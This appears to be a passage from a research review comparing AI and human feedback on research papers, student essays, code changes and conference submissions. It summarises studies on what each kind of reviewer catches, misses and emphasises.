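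For the first paper, the nine values of *p* must add up to 2.58, the average number of errors one referee finds. If all nine errors are equally easy to spot, each has a *p* of about 0.29, and three referees together find 5.7 of them, the maximum under the formula. If every referee sees the same few errors, the second and third referees add nothing. Real errors will fall somewhere between. For example, if 70 per cent of referees report each of three conspicuous errors and 8 per cent report each of six obscure ones, the average is still 2.58, but a panel of three would find 4.2 errors, nearly three of them conspicuous.

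The trials point to this middle ground. Reviewers found biased allocation much more easily than the average error, and Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. Deng and colleagues' topic counts showed that reviewers of ordinary papers also raise different topics from one another. Reviewers who raise different topics do not necessarily find different serious faults, but pooling the *BMJ* reports in threes and counting the distinct errors would test this directly.

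Referees also differ in how much they find. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the number of errors each referee found in the first *BMJ* paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all referees were equally good and all errors equally hard to find, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. One careful referee may therefore be more useful than two careless ones, and an editor who knows which referees tend to find more errors can choose a better panel than random selection would.

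Several referees will find more faults than one, but adding referees does not remove a bias they all share, such as a tendency to check a paper less carefully when they welcome its result. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent 210 referees one of two versions of a trial report, identical except that one described a positive finding and the other no difference between treatments. According to EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), referees detected more errors in the no-difference version and rated the methods more highly in the positive version, although the methods were the same.

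The gain also depends on someone combining the reports. Martyn's Socrates observes that half a dozen referees may read a paper rejected by several journals before it appears in print. If each journal sees only its own reports, and the author ignores those that came with rejections, the last editor doesn't benefit from the earlier reviews. Even at one journal, three reports contain three sets of minor complaints and false alarms, and the author has to find the serious points among them.

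An AI reviewer can therefore be compared with either a single referee or three referees together. If it reported 40 per cent of the nine major errors in the first *BMJ* paper, it would find 3.6, clearly more than the average referee. Three referees together would still find more, unless the errors they noticed were nearly all the same.

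## Do AI comments on essays stay at the level of the sentence?

When someone asks an AI model for comments on an essay without saying what to look for, most of the comments call for mechanical fixes. Teachers also write many such comments, but these make up a smaller share of their feedback. Current models comment on the argument when their instructions forbid remarks on grammar and spelling, but it is less clear that they identify the most important problem.

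*From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue* (Mah, Tan et al., 2025) compared AI comments on student writing with comments from 12 expert teachers. The models mostly corrected individual sentences and treated the students as novices who needed remedial help. The teachers commented at several levels and treated the students as authors with choices to make.

*Developing Language Models for Power-Affirming Writing Feedback* (Tan, Mah and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, quotes an example of the second kind of comment. To answer it, the student must develop the interpretation by explaining why else a character might be embarrassed by her family's Christmas and what this shows about her feelings towards her own culture. But the team also found that such feedback is uncommon even among expert teachers, so the contrast with AI may be weaker in an ordinary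 classroom.

A qualitative comparison can show that models have a habit, but not how strong it is. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) measured the strength of the habit in newer models. They took 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on 448 school essays, and gave essays and assignments from the same collection to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They asked each model to act as a middle school English teacher and write comments that would help the student revise, each attached to an exact excerpt, but didn't specify which kinds of problem to look for. They removed inaccurate and irrelevant comments from both groups, then had another model classify the rest.

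| What the comment does | Teachers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Asks for more text | 18% | 28% |
| Supplies a correction | 25% | 56% |
| Gives a command | 47% | 73% |

One comment can do several of these things, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent. A smaller share of the models' comments called for students to interpret their ideas, evaluate their own writing or connect parts of the essay. To help a student connect parts, a commenter might note that a passage seems to contradict an earlier point and ask how both can be true. Sommers wanted a teacher to write exactly that on the essay describing nuclear power as both a bad option and a safe one.

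These percentages measure emphasis, so they don't show that models find fewer substantive problems. The teachers left about 6.7 comments per essay, and roughly 3.5 of those did not ask for a mechanical fix. A model that wrote 13 comments per essay could match that number if only 27 per cent of them were non-mechanical, but the student would have to find those among nine or ten mechanical ones. The rule that every comment must quote an excerpt may also have discouraged both teachers and models from commenting on the essay as a whole.

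### When the instructions rule out grammar

Even early versions of ChatGPT could comment on an argument when the task called for it. In a 2024 study, Jacob Steiss and colleagues compared ChatGPT's feedback on 200 student essays with that of trained, experienced writing teachers. The teachers' feedback earned an average rating of 4.0 and ChatGPT's 3.6. According to The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT was slightly better at giving feedback on reasoning, argument and the use of evidence, the features the researchers had wanted everyone to focus on. It did not beat the teachers on any other quality, including whether the feedback prioritized the essential features of writing.

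In *FOXGLOVE*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Fourteen trained writing instructors commented on 69 argumentative essays by twelfth graders, with two instructors to each essay. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-Next 80B and Llama 3.3 70B, commented on the same essays under nearly identical instructions. Both the instructors and the models had to attach each comment to whole sentences and label it with one of five goals: position, claim, evidence, counterclaim or rebuttal. The instructions barred comments on grammar, punctuation, spelling and sentence structure.

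Under these rules, 40.0 per cent of the instructors' comments and 40.8 per cent of the models' comments concerned claims. The shares for the other four goals were also close. This is good evidence that current models can write about an argument, but it doesn't show what they do unprompted, because the task didn't allow instructors or models to comment on surface matters such as punctuation.

Liu and colleagues also did part of the reviewers' job. For each essay, they found the goals that earlier raters had judged the student not to have fully achieved, picked three at random, and gave the same three to every reviewer. The instructors and models therefore knew roughly where the essay fell short before they read it. They were also instructed not to mention the essay's worst problem if it lay outside those three goals. This design explains some of the agreement over how to divide the comments.

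Reviewers had more freedom in choosing which sentences to comment on, and their choices differed. The instructors highlighted 42.8 per cent of an essay on average, compared with 82.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 88.3 per cent for GPT-5.2. Llama and Qwen were closer to the instructors, at 53.8 and 46.2 per cent. An instructor wrote about 190 words of feedback per essay, while GPT-5.2 wrote about 640 and Claude about 740. The essays averaged 423 words, so feedback from either of those two models was, on average, longer than the essay.

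A long review is easier to use if it says what to fix first. Liu and colleagues asked every reviewer to rank their three most urgent comments. When two reviewers ranked comments on overlapping sentences, they gave the same rank in 38.5 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent if they had ranked at random. Their ranks differed by 0.79 places on average, compared with 0.89 for random ranking.

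That is very weak agreement, but it isn't evidence against AI in particular. The 38.5 per cent covers pairs of instructors and pairs of models as well as mixed pairs, so the instructors may have disagreed with one another just as much. Two comments on the same sentence can also concern different goals, one of which may well be more urgent. Without an agreed list of each essay's serious faults, nobody can say whose ranking was better.

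### How much of the higher rating is length?

Liu and colleagues then had two other college instructors rate 105 of the comments, on five essays, without knowing who or what had written them. On comments about particular passages, the models scored higher on six of seven qualities. The last column of the table shows the gap after adjusting for length.

| Quality (rated 1 to 5) | Instructors | AI models | Difference | Difference at equal length |
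|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1.96 | 3.80 | +1.85 | +0.45 |
| Actionability | 2.21 | 3.61 | +1.40 | +0.42 |
| Accuracy of content | 3.71 | 4.35 | +0.65 | +0.24 |
| Clarity | 2.85 | 3.42 | +0.57 | +0.12 |
| Relevance to the goal | 3.93 | 4.35 | +0.43 | +0.17 |
| Accuracy of location | 4.19 | 4.38 | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| Tone | 3.35 | 3.17 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

The adjustment is based on an estimate of how much each rating rises with every extra word, which is 0.033 points for specificity. The models' comments in this sample were about 42 words longer than the instructors', and 42 × 0.033 is about 1.4. Subtracting that from the original gap of 1.85 leaves 0.45.

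This calculation probably takes too much away from the models. Most of the long comments were theirs, so if their comments were better for some reason other than length, the calculation would attribute part of that advantage to length. The extra words may also be useful, since explaining why a piece of evidence fails takes more words than writing "weak evidence". However, the writers were twelfth graders, and by a standard readability formula the models' comments were at about a college-graduate level and the instructors' at about a ninth-grade level.

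The two raters agreed only modestly, and five essays is a small sample. More importantly, none of the seven qualities they rated covers whether a comment addresses the essay's main problem. "Relevance" meant relevance to the goal Liu and colleagues had assigned. A clear, accurate and specific comment on a weak rebuttal could score five out of five even if the essay's central claim had no support. The ratings also do not show whether students revise better with these comments.

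### Above the sentence and still beside the point

A comment that isn't about grammar can still fail to help with the argument. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, collected instructors' comments on 1,966 paragraphs from university courses in composition, English as a second language and fiction. They gave six older models the whole essay, the assignment and the marking criteria, and had them comment on the same paragraphs.

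In one of the paragraphs, a student lists things they and their twin both love, including new singers, the musical *Hamilton* and a set of superhero programmes. The instructor praised the details but asked what central idea they supported and who the essay was for. Llama 3.1 8B suggested more varied sentences, and Gemini 2 Flash flagged that too many sentences contained "I love". Mistral 7B suggested adding more specific details and personal examples, though the paragraph already has plenty of both.

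Mistral's suggestion would count as higher-order in Reigstad and McAndrew's scheme because it concerns development. It was also typical. Across the three courses, more than half of the comments from each of Gemini 2 Flash, Mistral 7B and a large Qwen model were requests for elaboration. Such requests are sometimes appropriate, but a model can make one about almost any paragraph without working out the paragraph's purpose.

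Almousa and colleagues also checked whether comments changed from one draft to the next. In the composition course, 10.7 per cent of the instructor's comments on first drafts pointed out mistakes, compared with 23.8 per cent of those on second drafts. Bean recommends this order. Gemini 2 Flash did the reverse, pointing out mistakes in 27.1 per cent of its comments on first drafts and 11.8 per cent of those on second drafts, although the prompt specified which draft it was reading. The comparison includes only one instructor, whose habits may not be typical.

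Vague comments are also a problem in longer work. In *Stretching AI's reach*, Lo, Wong and colleagues tested a feedback system built on GPT-4 Turbo on research reports of about 1,500 words by 37 undergraduates in Hong Kong. To keep the system from dwelling on local matters, its designers gave it nine marking criteria and required a comment on each, supported by specific examples from the draft. The comments covered all nine criteria and most were accurate, but more than half contained no concrete example, and many reused phrases from the criteria. A student told to integrate sources better still has to work out which sources are the problem.

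Few studies of student essays have measured whether a model can find the main problem in a piece of writing. The closest evidence comes from work on fiction. In *Help me write a story*, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether AI feedback on stories was correct, specific and relevant, and separately whether it detected what was wrong. Liu and colleagues cite the study among those in which AI feedback missed the most important issue in a draft, and Almousa and colleagues cite it as evidence that models have limited ability to identify problems in writing.

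### What models reward when they give marks

Marks also indicate what a model treats as important, because marking involves weighing an essay's faults against its merits. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, had six GPT and Llama models mark more than 5,000 essays and explain each mark. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. On a set of school essays, two human markers scored 0.72 with each other, while no model scored above 0.30 with the human markers. The best model result on a separate set of essays by second-language writers was 0.34.

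The researchers then read the essays on which people and models disagreed most. Some were short and undeveloped, and people had given them very low marks. The models gave these essays higher marks, often commenting that they did address the question. Other essays had earned full marks from people despite slips in spelling or punctuation. The models gave these lower marks and pointed out the slips when explaining why.

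The models' tendency to avoid the extremes of the scale accounts for part of this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show that they give more weight to spelling than to ideas. People gave most of the short essays low marks and most of the long ones high marks, so a marker who kept every mark near the middle would overrate the short essays and underrate the long ones even if they ignored spelling. The models' explanations are better evidence that the errors affected the marks, since the models mentioned the errors unasked. But Mathew and colleagues identified this pattern by reading selected essays. To test it, someone would have to correct only the spelling in a strong essay and see how much the mark rises.

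### Second-language writers

Many studies of AI feedback look at people writing in a second language, and corrections may be just what these writers need. Cengiz and Yigitoglu Aptoula (2025), in *Comparing AI and human feedback at higher education*, used 117 texts by Turkish students at beginner to intermediate level. Three instructors commented on the texts as part of their normal teaching. GPT-4o commented on the same texts, using a prompt that described the course, listed the areas to cover and included a sample text with feedback. About 88 per cent of GPT-4o's comments were correct and suited to the student's level.

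GPT-4o made 68 per cent of the instructors' comments on mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters) and 65 per cent of those on grammar, but only 23 per cent for both content and organisation. The prompt had asked for comments in five areas, including these two, so the low figures can't be due to the prompt leaving them out.

Even two careful readers would show some of this difference. The misspelling "recieve" has only one correction, so anyone who comments on it will say the same thing. But one teacher might ask for an example in a thin paragraph, while another might suggest cutting the paragraph. Cengiz and Yigitoglu Aptoula did not report how often two instructors would match each other on content, so the 23 per cent can't be read as a detection rate.

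Other research on second-language writers has produced conflicting results. In their review of it, Lo and colleagues describe two studies from 2024. Guo and Wang found that AI divided its comments among content, organisation and language more evenly than teachers did. Lin and Crosthwaite found that GPT-4 concentrated on local matters and often rewrote sentences that were already correct. Both teams used fairly simple prompts.

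In a 2023 study that Lo's team also describes, Yoon and colleagues asked a model for feedback on coherence. The model tended to call a text coherent if it contained linking words, even where the reasoning had obvious gaps, and to criticise coherent texts that had few linking words. Its comments were about structure, but it seems to have based them on surface features, so a student could satisfy it by adding a "therefore" without fixing the reasoning.

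Information about the writer can also change a model's comments. Mei Tan and Lena Phalen asked four older models, including GPT-4o, for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students, then attached randomly chosen descriptions of the writer to the essays (Education Week, 2026). Tan (2026) reports in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback* that feedback shifted towards correction when the student was described as learning English. Because the descriptions were random, the quality of the writing can't explain the shift. A teacher who adds this detail to get more suitable advice may get less advice on the argument.

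### What newer models and better prompts change

Before today's language models, automated feedback mostly consisted of finding and correcting grammatical errors, according to *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025). Models have since become better at discussing arguments, but it is hard to measure by how much. Teachers' feedback was rated higher than ChatGPT's in the study by Steiss and colleagues, but lower than that of newer models in FOXGLOVE. The two studies used different essays and standards, and much of the newer models' lead was associated with the greater length of their feedback.

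Mathew and colleagues compared successive models on the same essays, which is a fairer test of the effect of a model's age. For one set of essays, they estimated which remarks in a model's explanation best predicted its mark. For GPT-3.5 these were criticisms of mechanics, style and organisation, and for GPT-4.1 they were mainly praise for ideas. GPT-5 mini fell between the two, with praise for ideas and criticism of style and organisation both important predictors. The newer models seem to give less weight to mechanics, but their marks did not get steadily closer to human marks. GPT-5 mini's marks were closer to human marks than GPT-4.1's on the school essays, but further from them on essays by second-language writers.

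The prompt makes a larger difference to what the comments are about. GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B were included both in the study where 73 per cent of AI comments were requests for mechanical fixes and in FOXGLOVE, where the instructions confined comments to the argument. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models had different instructions. Anyone who wants comments on an argument should therefore tell the model to comment only on that.

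Less direct instructions work less well. When Tan and colleagues asked for 20 comments reflecting "diverse instructional values", or for a random sample of possible comments, requests for mechanical fixes fell by only 9 per cent. Almousa and colleagues gave six models the names and definitions of the kinds of comment teachers write, and in five of them the mix of comments became less like the teachers'.

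Newer models and better prompts have not much improved the comments that depend on seeing how one part of an essay relates to another. Models also still ask few questions. In FOXGLOVE, instructors asked 0.85 questions per 100 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.62 and GPT-5.2 asked 0.05. Teachers often use questions to get a student to reconsider an idea, though a question isn't automatically better than a statement.

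A model trained on teachers' comments can reproduce their questions without the judgement behind them. Tan and colleagues trained two small models this way. Questions appeared in 41.5 per cent of the models' comments, compared with 27 per cent of the comments they were trained on, but only three-quarters of the models' comments were acceptably accurate and relevant. The models also repeated stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" That would be an excellent comment on the quiet corridors at Hill Road School. But if a model also writes it beside the other paragraphs, the student can't tell that this is the one where it matters.

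## Do AI code reviewers catch design faults or only local ones?

AI code reviewers can catch some design faults when asked to look for them and given access to the rest of the project. In everyday use, almost all of their comments on particular lines suggest improvements or report defects, but the main study of those comments doesn't show how many concern the design.

### What the reviewer sees

Programmers on a shared project usually propose a change as a *pull request*, a set of edits with a title and a description, which others review before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer sees a *diff*, which shows the added and removed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. Reviewers can attach an inline comment to particular lines or comment on the whole request.

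Suppose an online shop wants to give students 10 per cent off. A programmer submits this change, in which a plus sign marks each new line:

```
  def checkout_total(basket):
      total = sum(item.price for item in basket.items)
+     if basket.customer.is_student:
+         total = total * 0.9
      return total
```

If the programmer had typed 0.09, students would get 91 per cent off, and a reviewer could see the mistake in the diff. The new lines are correct as written. But `invoice_total`, a function in a file the programmer didn't touch, adds up the prices separately without the student discount, so a student who pays £90 at the checkout will receive an invoice for £100. The underlying fault is that two parts of the program calculate the same price, and the diff doesn't show the second one.

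A reviewer with access to the whole project could search for other code that calculates prices, and one with only the diff could still ask the programmer whether there is any. Some AI reviewers get only the title, description and diff, while AI agents can open other files and run programming tools.

### What AI reviewers comment on

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 inline conversations from 300 open-source projects for *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit started 155,397 of them, and in over 99 per cent of those the pull request came from a person, though some of these people may have written the code with AI. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the first comment in each conversation into the nine categories that Bacchelli and Bird used at Microsoft.

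More than 95 per cent of the AI comments suggested a code improvement or reported a defect. About half of the human comments suggested improvements. But when people reviewed human-written code, 31 per cent of their comments were attempts to understand the change, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" AI agents almost never made such comments, and rarely passed on knowledge about the project. They made a few comments about testing and about effects on other parts of the system.

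The lack of questions could matter a great deal for catching design faults. A reviewer who had never seen the invoice code would still expose the shop's problem by asking, "Does anything else calculate this total?" An AI agent that doesn't ask has to find the other function itself.

Still, the 95 per cent figure doesn't show that the AI comments were superficial. "Code improvement" includes clarity, style, structure and maintainability, so renaming a variable counts the same as merging two price calculations. The study also leaves out comments on the pull request as a whole, where a reviewer would naturally object to the entire approach.

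AI comments on human-written code averaged 29.6 tokens per line of code discussed, compared with 4.1 for human comments. Zhong and colleagues read 100 comments and found that people and AI agents identified the same core problems and proposed the same fixes. The AI comments also contained severity labels, summary titles, evidence from automated checking tools and lists of other files to update. Much of this is presentation, but a list of other files could lead the shop's programmer to the invoices. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often these lists appeared or whether they were right.

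Reviewers can also attach replacement code to a comment. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit brought the line closer to the suggested code and remained in the merged version.

| Type of suggestion | From people | Adopted | From AI agents | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code improvement | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
| Defect | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| All types | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

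AI agents made so many suggestions that programmers adopted about as many from them (roughly 14,600) as from people (roughly 14,500). Of these, about 5,500 from AI agents and 330 from people addressed defects. This doesn't show that AI agents found more real defects, because people may have described many defects in words and left the fix to the code's author. Only a fifth of the conversations that people started included replacement code, compared with 57 per cent of those that AI agents started.

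The "defect" label also covers reports of defects that may not exist. One AI agent warned that a missing prefix on a name would stop the program from compiling. The programmer replied that this was not a problem because the project supplied the prefix elsewhere. Not seeing the rest of the project can therefore cause false positives as well as missed faults. In a sample of 383 rejected AI suggestions, 28.7 per cent were incorrect. For another 24.0 per cent, the programmer fixed the problem in a different way, so the adoption rate understates how often the AI agents found real problems.

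Adoption rates are also weak evidence about design, because replacement code usually changes only a few lines. Rewriting the two new lines in the diff, for example, wouldn't fix the shop's pricing. On average, adopted AI suggestions added more branches and statements than adopted human ones. This may be because AI reviewers tend to patch individual cases, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

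### Faster reviews, but of what quality?

The same four researchers then examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects, before and after the projects began using AI reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, conclude that AI agents sped up reviews in many projects without improving their quality. They measure speed in days per thousand lines of changed code, and the risk of poor quality by six "smells", or warning signs in the review process:

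- **Sleeping review:** the decision takes more than two days.
- **Review buddies:** one reviewer covers at least half of an author's pull requests.
- **Large changeset:** the change exceeds 500 lines.
- **Ping-pong:** reviewers request changes more than three times.
- **Missing context:** the description is empty or lacks a link to background information.
- **Lack of review:** nobody except the author takes part.

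None of these shows whether the reviewer found any faults. The increase in smells came mainly from "review buddies", which means relying on one reviewer. It affected 16 per cent of pull requests that only people reviewed, 53 per cent of those with AI agents and 60 per cent of those with simpler AI reviewers. A team that sets up one AI tool to review every change will trigger this smell automatically. Relying on one reviewer may well narrow the feedback, but this count can't show that the reviews missed more faults.

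The study's findings on how people behave alongside AI agents are more relevant to design. Reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were faster than human-only reviews in two of the three groups of projects. In 75 to 95 per cent of these reviews, agents posted a summary of the change and a person replied with a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." If people stop asking why a change is necessary and agents don't ask either, a design fault may pass without discussion. The study did not check the merged code to see whether this happened.

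### How many known bugs do they find?

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI reviewers on faults that had cost the Chinese video company Kuaishou money, and traced each fault to the change that introduced it. The published percentages correspond to 45 faults. These are serious by definition, but the main results don't separate local faults from structural ones.

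The system first collects code related to the change. It can trace variables and add the signatures (names and inputs) of any functions that the code calls. Several AI reviewers then write comments and rate each one on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is real and how serious it is. The system discards low-rated comments and keeps only the most serious of the rest. Another stage merges the reviewers' lists and removes any comment that only one reviewer made. An optional final "validator" checks the remaining comments against the code.

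The researchers' two main measures are *key bug inclusion*, the share of these serious faults that the system detects, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of its comments that are irrelevant or wrong. The published figures are consistent with a strict count in which any comment that misses the known fault is a false alarm, even if it identifies another real problem. The rate therefore depends on how many other comments accompany the important one, as well as on how often the system is wrong.

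| System | Key bug inclusion | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier review models | 0–2% | About 98% |
| Qwen2 72B, no validator | 42% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no validator | 31% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with validator | 20% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no validator | 20% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with validator | 2% | 37% |

Filtering made the reviews easier to read but discarded comments about serious faults. The validator reduced the number of known faults reported in the final review from 14 to 9 with the larger Llama model, and from 9 to 1 with the smaller one. These are old models, but a newer system that filters its comments could face the same trade-off.

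Adding the signatures of called functions had mixed effects. Without the validator, two of the five models found one more fault each, two found fewer, and one found the same number. In the shop example, the signatures wouldn't help because `checkout_total` doesn't call `invoice_total`. A reviewer would have to search for code that does the same job.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, uses 174 bugs from open-source Python projects that programmers had later fixed, and traces each to the pull request that introduced it. The bugs come from a collection that predates the widespread use of coding agents, so the code is probably almost all human work. GPT-5.2 found 33.0 per cent of the bugs when it reviewed each change and then looked again for anything it had missed. The smaller GPT-5-mini found 33.7 per cent.

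Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1 per cent, although AI judges rated 78.0 per cent of its comments as useful. "Useful" included valid remarks on style and maintainability, so a programmer could follow reasonable advice and still merge the bug. The share of the same comments rated useful ranged from 58.1 to 98.1 per cent, depending on the judge.

The benchmark also breaks down the detection rates by type and severity of bug. The figures below are for reviews with a second look.

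| Model | Logic bugs (144) | Interface and integration bugs (19) | Medium severity (105) | High severity (56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.9% | 29.8% | 27.0% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.9% | 24.6% | 20.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.1% | 14.0% | 12.7% | 16.1% |

The two GPT-5 models found a larger share of high-severity bugs than of medium ones. All four models found about the same share of bugs between components as of logic bugs, but there were just 19 of the former, and the models saw only the title, description and diff. Pereira and colleagues had used an AI filter to remove bugs that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code change, which makes the test fairer but excludes faults like the shop's. The benchmark's "structural" category consists of logic bugs, including wrong conditions and arithmetic, so a high score in it isn't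 evidence about design.

Detection rates look much better in Zheng, Wang and colleagues' *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of 2,269 reviews that went through at least two rounds. The answer key is the problems that human reviewers raised, about two-thirds of which concerned maintainability, documentation or tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 63.0 per cent of the problems, and 57.9 per cent of its reports were correct. GPT-5.2 found 56.1 per cent, and 62.2 per cent of its reports were correct.

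However, the models also received the discussion so far, so a model could report an unresolved problem after reading a human reviewer's complaint about it. This tests whether a model can follow a review, which is useful but not comparable to finding a bug unaided. Even with this help, the models were more likely to miss problems that were not obvious or that required a deeper understanding of the code.

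In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), by contrast, models reviewed small, self-contained modules of hardware code, 6 to 134 lines long. They rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Most of the modules came from a public benchmark whose reference answers may have been in the models' training data, so the detection rates could be too high. Still, the result suggests that false positives, rather than missed bugs, can be the main problem when the reviewer has all the relevant code.

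### Can they judge the design itself?

Some design questions don't involve bugs. *Refactoring*, for example, means reorganising code without changing what it does, so a reviewer has to judge whether the new version is easier to understand and maintain. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed two AI models 146 pairs of Java code and asked which version in each pair was better. ChatGPT 5-mini chose the refactored version in 91.8 per cent of pairs and LLaMA 4 Scout did so in 82.9 per cent. The researchers describe these choices as agreement with human reviewers.

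This is weak evidence that the models can judge design. The refactored version always came second and was always the right answer, so a program that printed "code 2" every time would have scored 100 per cent. To test whether a model can tell a good change from a bad one, the researchers would have needed to vary the order and include refactorings that made the code worse.

In 33 pairs, at least one model failed to choose the refactored version, which the study counted as the correct answer. In 24 of these, the programmer had moved part of a function into a new function, which can affect how the code shares information. In the other 9, the programmer had renamed a variable. That is 29 per cent of the pairs with a new function and 15 per cent of those with a new name. Amorim and colleagues attribute 13 of the disagreements to missing context and 8 to a preference for neat style and naming.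 These explanations may be unreliable, because some of the examples contradict the scoring. In one, LLaMA supposedly disagreed with people by preferring the refactored version.

The most direct test of design review comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies *design trade-offs*, where several solutions would work but have different advantages. For example, one proposed change had to erase a large block of memory before reusing it. The programmer chose a function that does this quickly, but reviewers suggested one that pauses to let other tasks run. Both erase the memory correctly, so a reviewer checking only for bugs would find nothing wrong.

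In a sample of 600 review discussions, about 60 per cent involved at least one such decision. For their benchmark, the researchers selected 79 trade-offs from 72 sets of changes. In each case, human reviewers had discussed at least two plausible options, and the final code differed from the original proposal as a result. The researchers gave the AI systems the original proposal and the project's code at that time, and told them to look for design trade-offs. The systems earned full credit for identifying the same trade-off as the human reviewers and half credit for identifying part of it.

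| Review system | Model | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24% | 14% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 17% |
| Sashiko | GPT-5.6 Luna | 36% | 15% |
| DesignLore | GPT-5.6 Luna | 41% | 19% |
| Sashiko | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 51% | 17% |
| DesignLore | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 65% | 19% |

OpenCode and Codex are general coding agents, and Sashiko is a specialised reviewer for the Linux kernel. DesignLore, the researchers' own system, adds records of past design decisions to OpenCode. It finds earlier discussions of similar problems, lists possible concerns and checks each one against the current code.

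Zhou and colleagues emphasise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which reached only 0.297 for the best system. This score may understate the reviewers' performance, because the answer key contains only about one trade-off per set of changes. If a reviewer raises six sound design points and one matches the key, its precision is 17 per cent. The detection rate is therefore more informative. It was 65 per cent, with half credit for partial answers, which is still high enough to show that AI reviewers aren't confined to local faults.

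The choice of model made a larger difference than the records of past decisions. Changing Sashiko's model from Claude Haiku 4.5 to DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash raised its detection rate from 23 to 51 per cent. When both systems used the same model, DesignLore outperformed Sashiko by at most 14 percentage points. The researchers used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 to judge the results but did not test them as reviewers, so newer models may do better.

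Some of these trade-offs are not serious faults, since the original proposal sometimes worked well. The benchmark doesn't grade them by importance or check whether a system puts the important ones first. It also can't show what the systems would report if they weren't told to look for design problems.

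## What do AI referee reports criticise in research papers?

AI referee reports mostly criticise a paper's methods and experiments. They criticise the writing less often than human reviewers do, whereas AI comments on essays focus heavily on the sentences. But they rarely criticise an idea as unoriginal, and people who receive them often say that they give minor issues too much weight.

### The AAAI-26 trial

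*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, supplied an AI review for all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Each AI review was clearly labelled, appeared beside at least two human reviews, and gave no score or recommendation. The system ran on GPT-5 and reviewed each paper in stages, one of them devoted to presentation.

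The organisers asked authors, reviewers and senior committee members to judge individual reviews, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the difference between the average ratings of AI and human reviews.

| Quality of the review | Difference | Rated better |
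|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 | AI |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | 0.61 | AI |
| Useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 | AI |
| Useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 | AI |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 | AI |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 | Human |
| Not making technical errors of its own | 0.22 | Human |
| Not making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 | Human |

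The strengths and weaknesses of AI reviews may both come from listing everything, which raises more points that the author hadn't considered but also more that hardly matter. One author wrote that the AI review raised almost all the necessary concerns but sometimes leaned towards "exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization". If so, the system reported the serious problems but didn't put them ahead of the rest.

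Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which Biswas and colleagues sorted into themes using an AI model. The most frequent complaint about the AI reviews was poor assessment of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other complaints were nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings of the paper and little knowledge of its field.

The ratings don't fully agree with the most frequent complaint. Going by the questionnaire, the ninth quality was how accurately the review conveyed the paper's significance and impact. AI reviews also scored higher than human ones on this quality, but by a smaller margin. Both results can be true because the ratings compare AI reviews with human ones, which may also be poor at judging significance, while a written complaint can be about the AI review alone. The comments also come from a small minority of respondents.

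In answer to further questions about the AI reviews alone, 49.4 per cent of reviewers and senior committee members agreed that the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14.0 per cent disagreed. Almost as many, 46.6 per cent, agreed that it had found concerns a human would have struggled to catch. Neither question covered how serious those points were. Only 13.8 per cent said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, so most of what it added was either not decisive or not persuasive.

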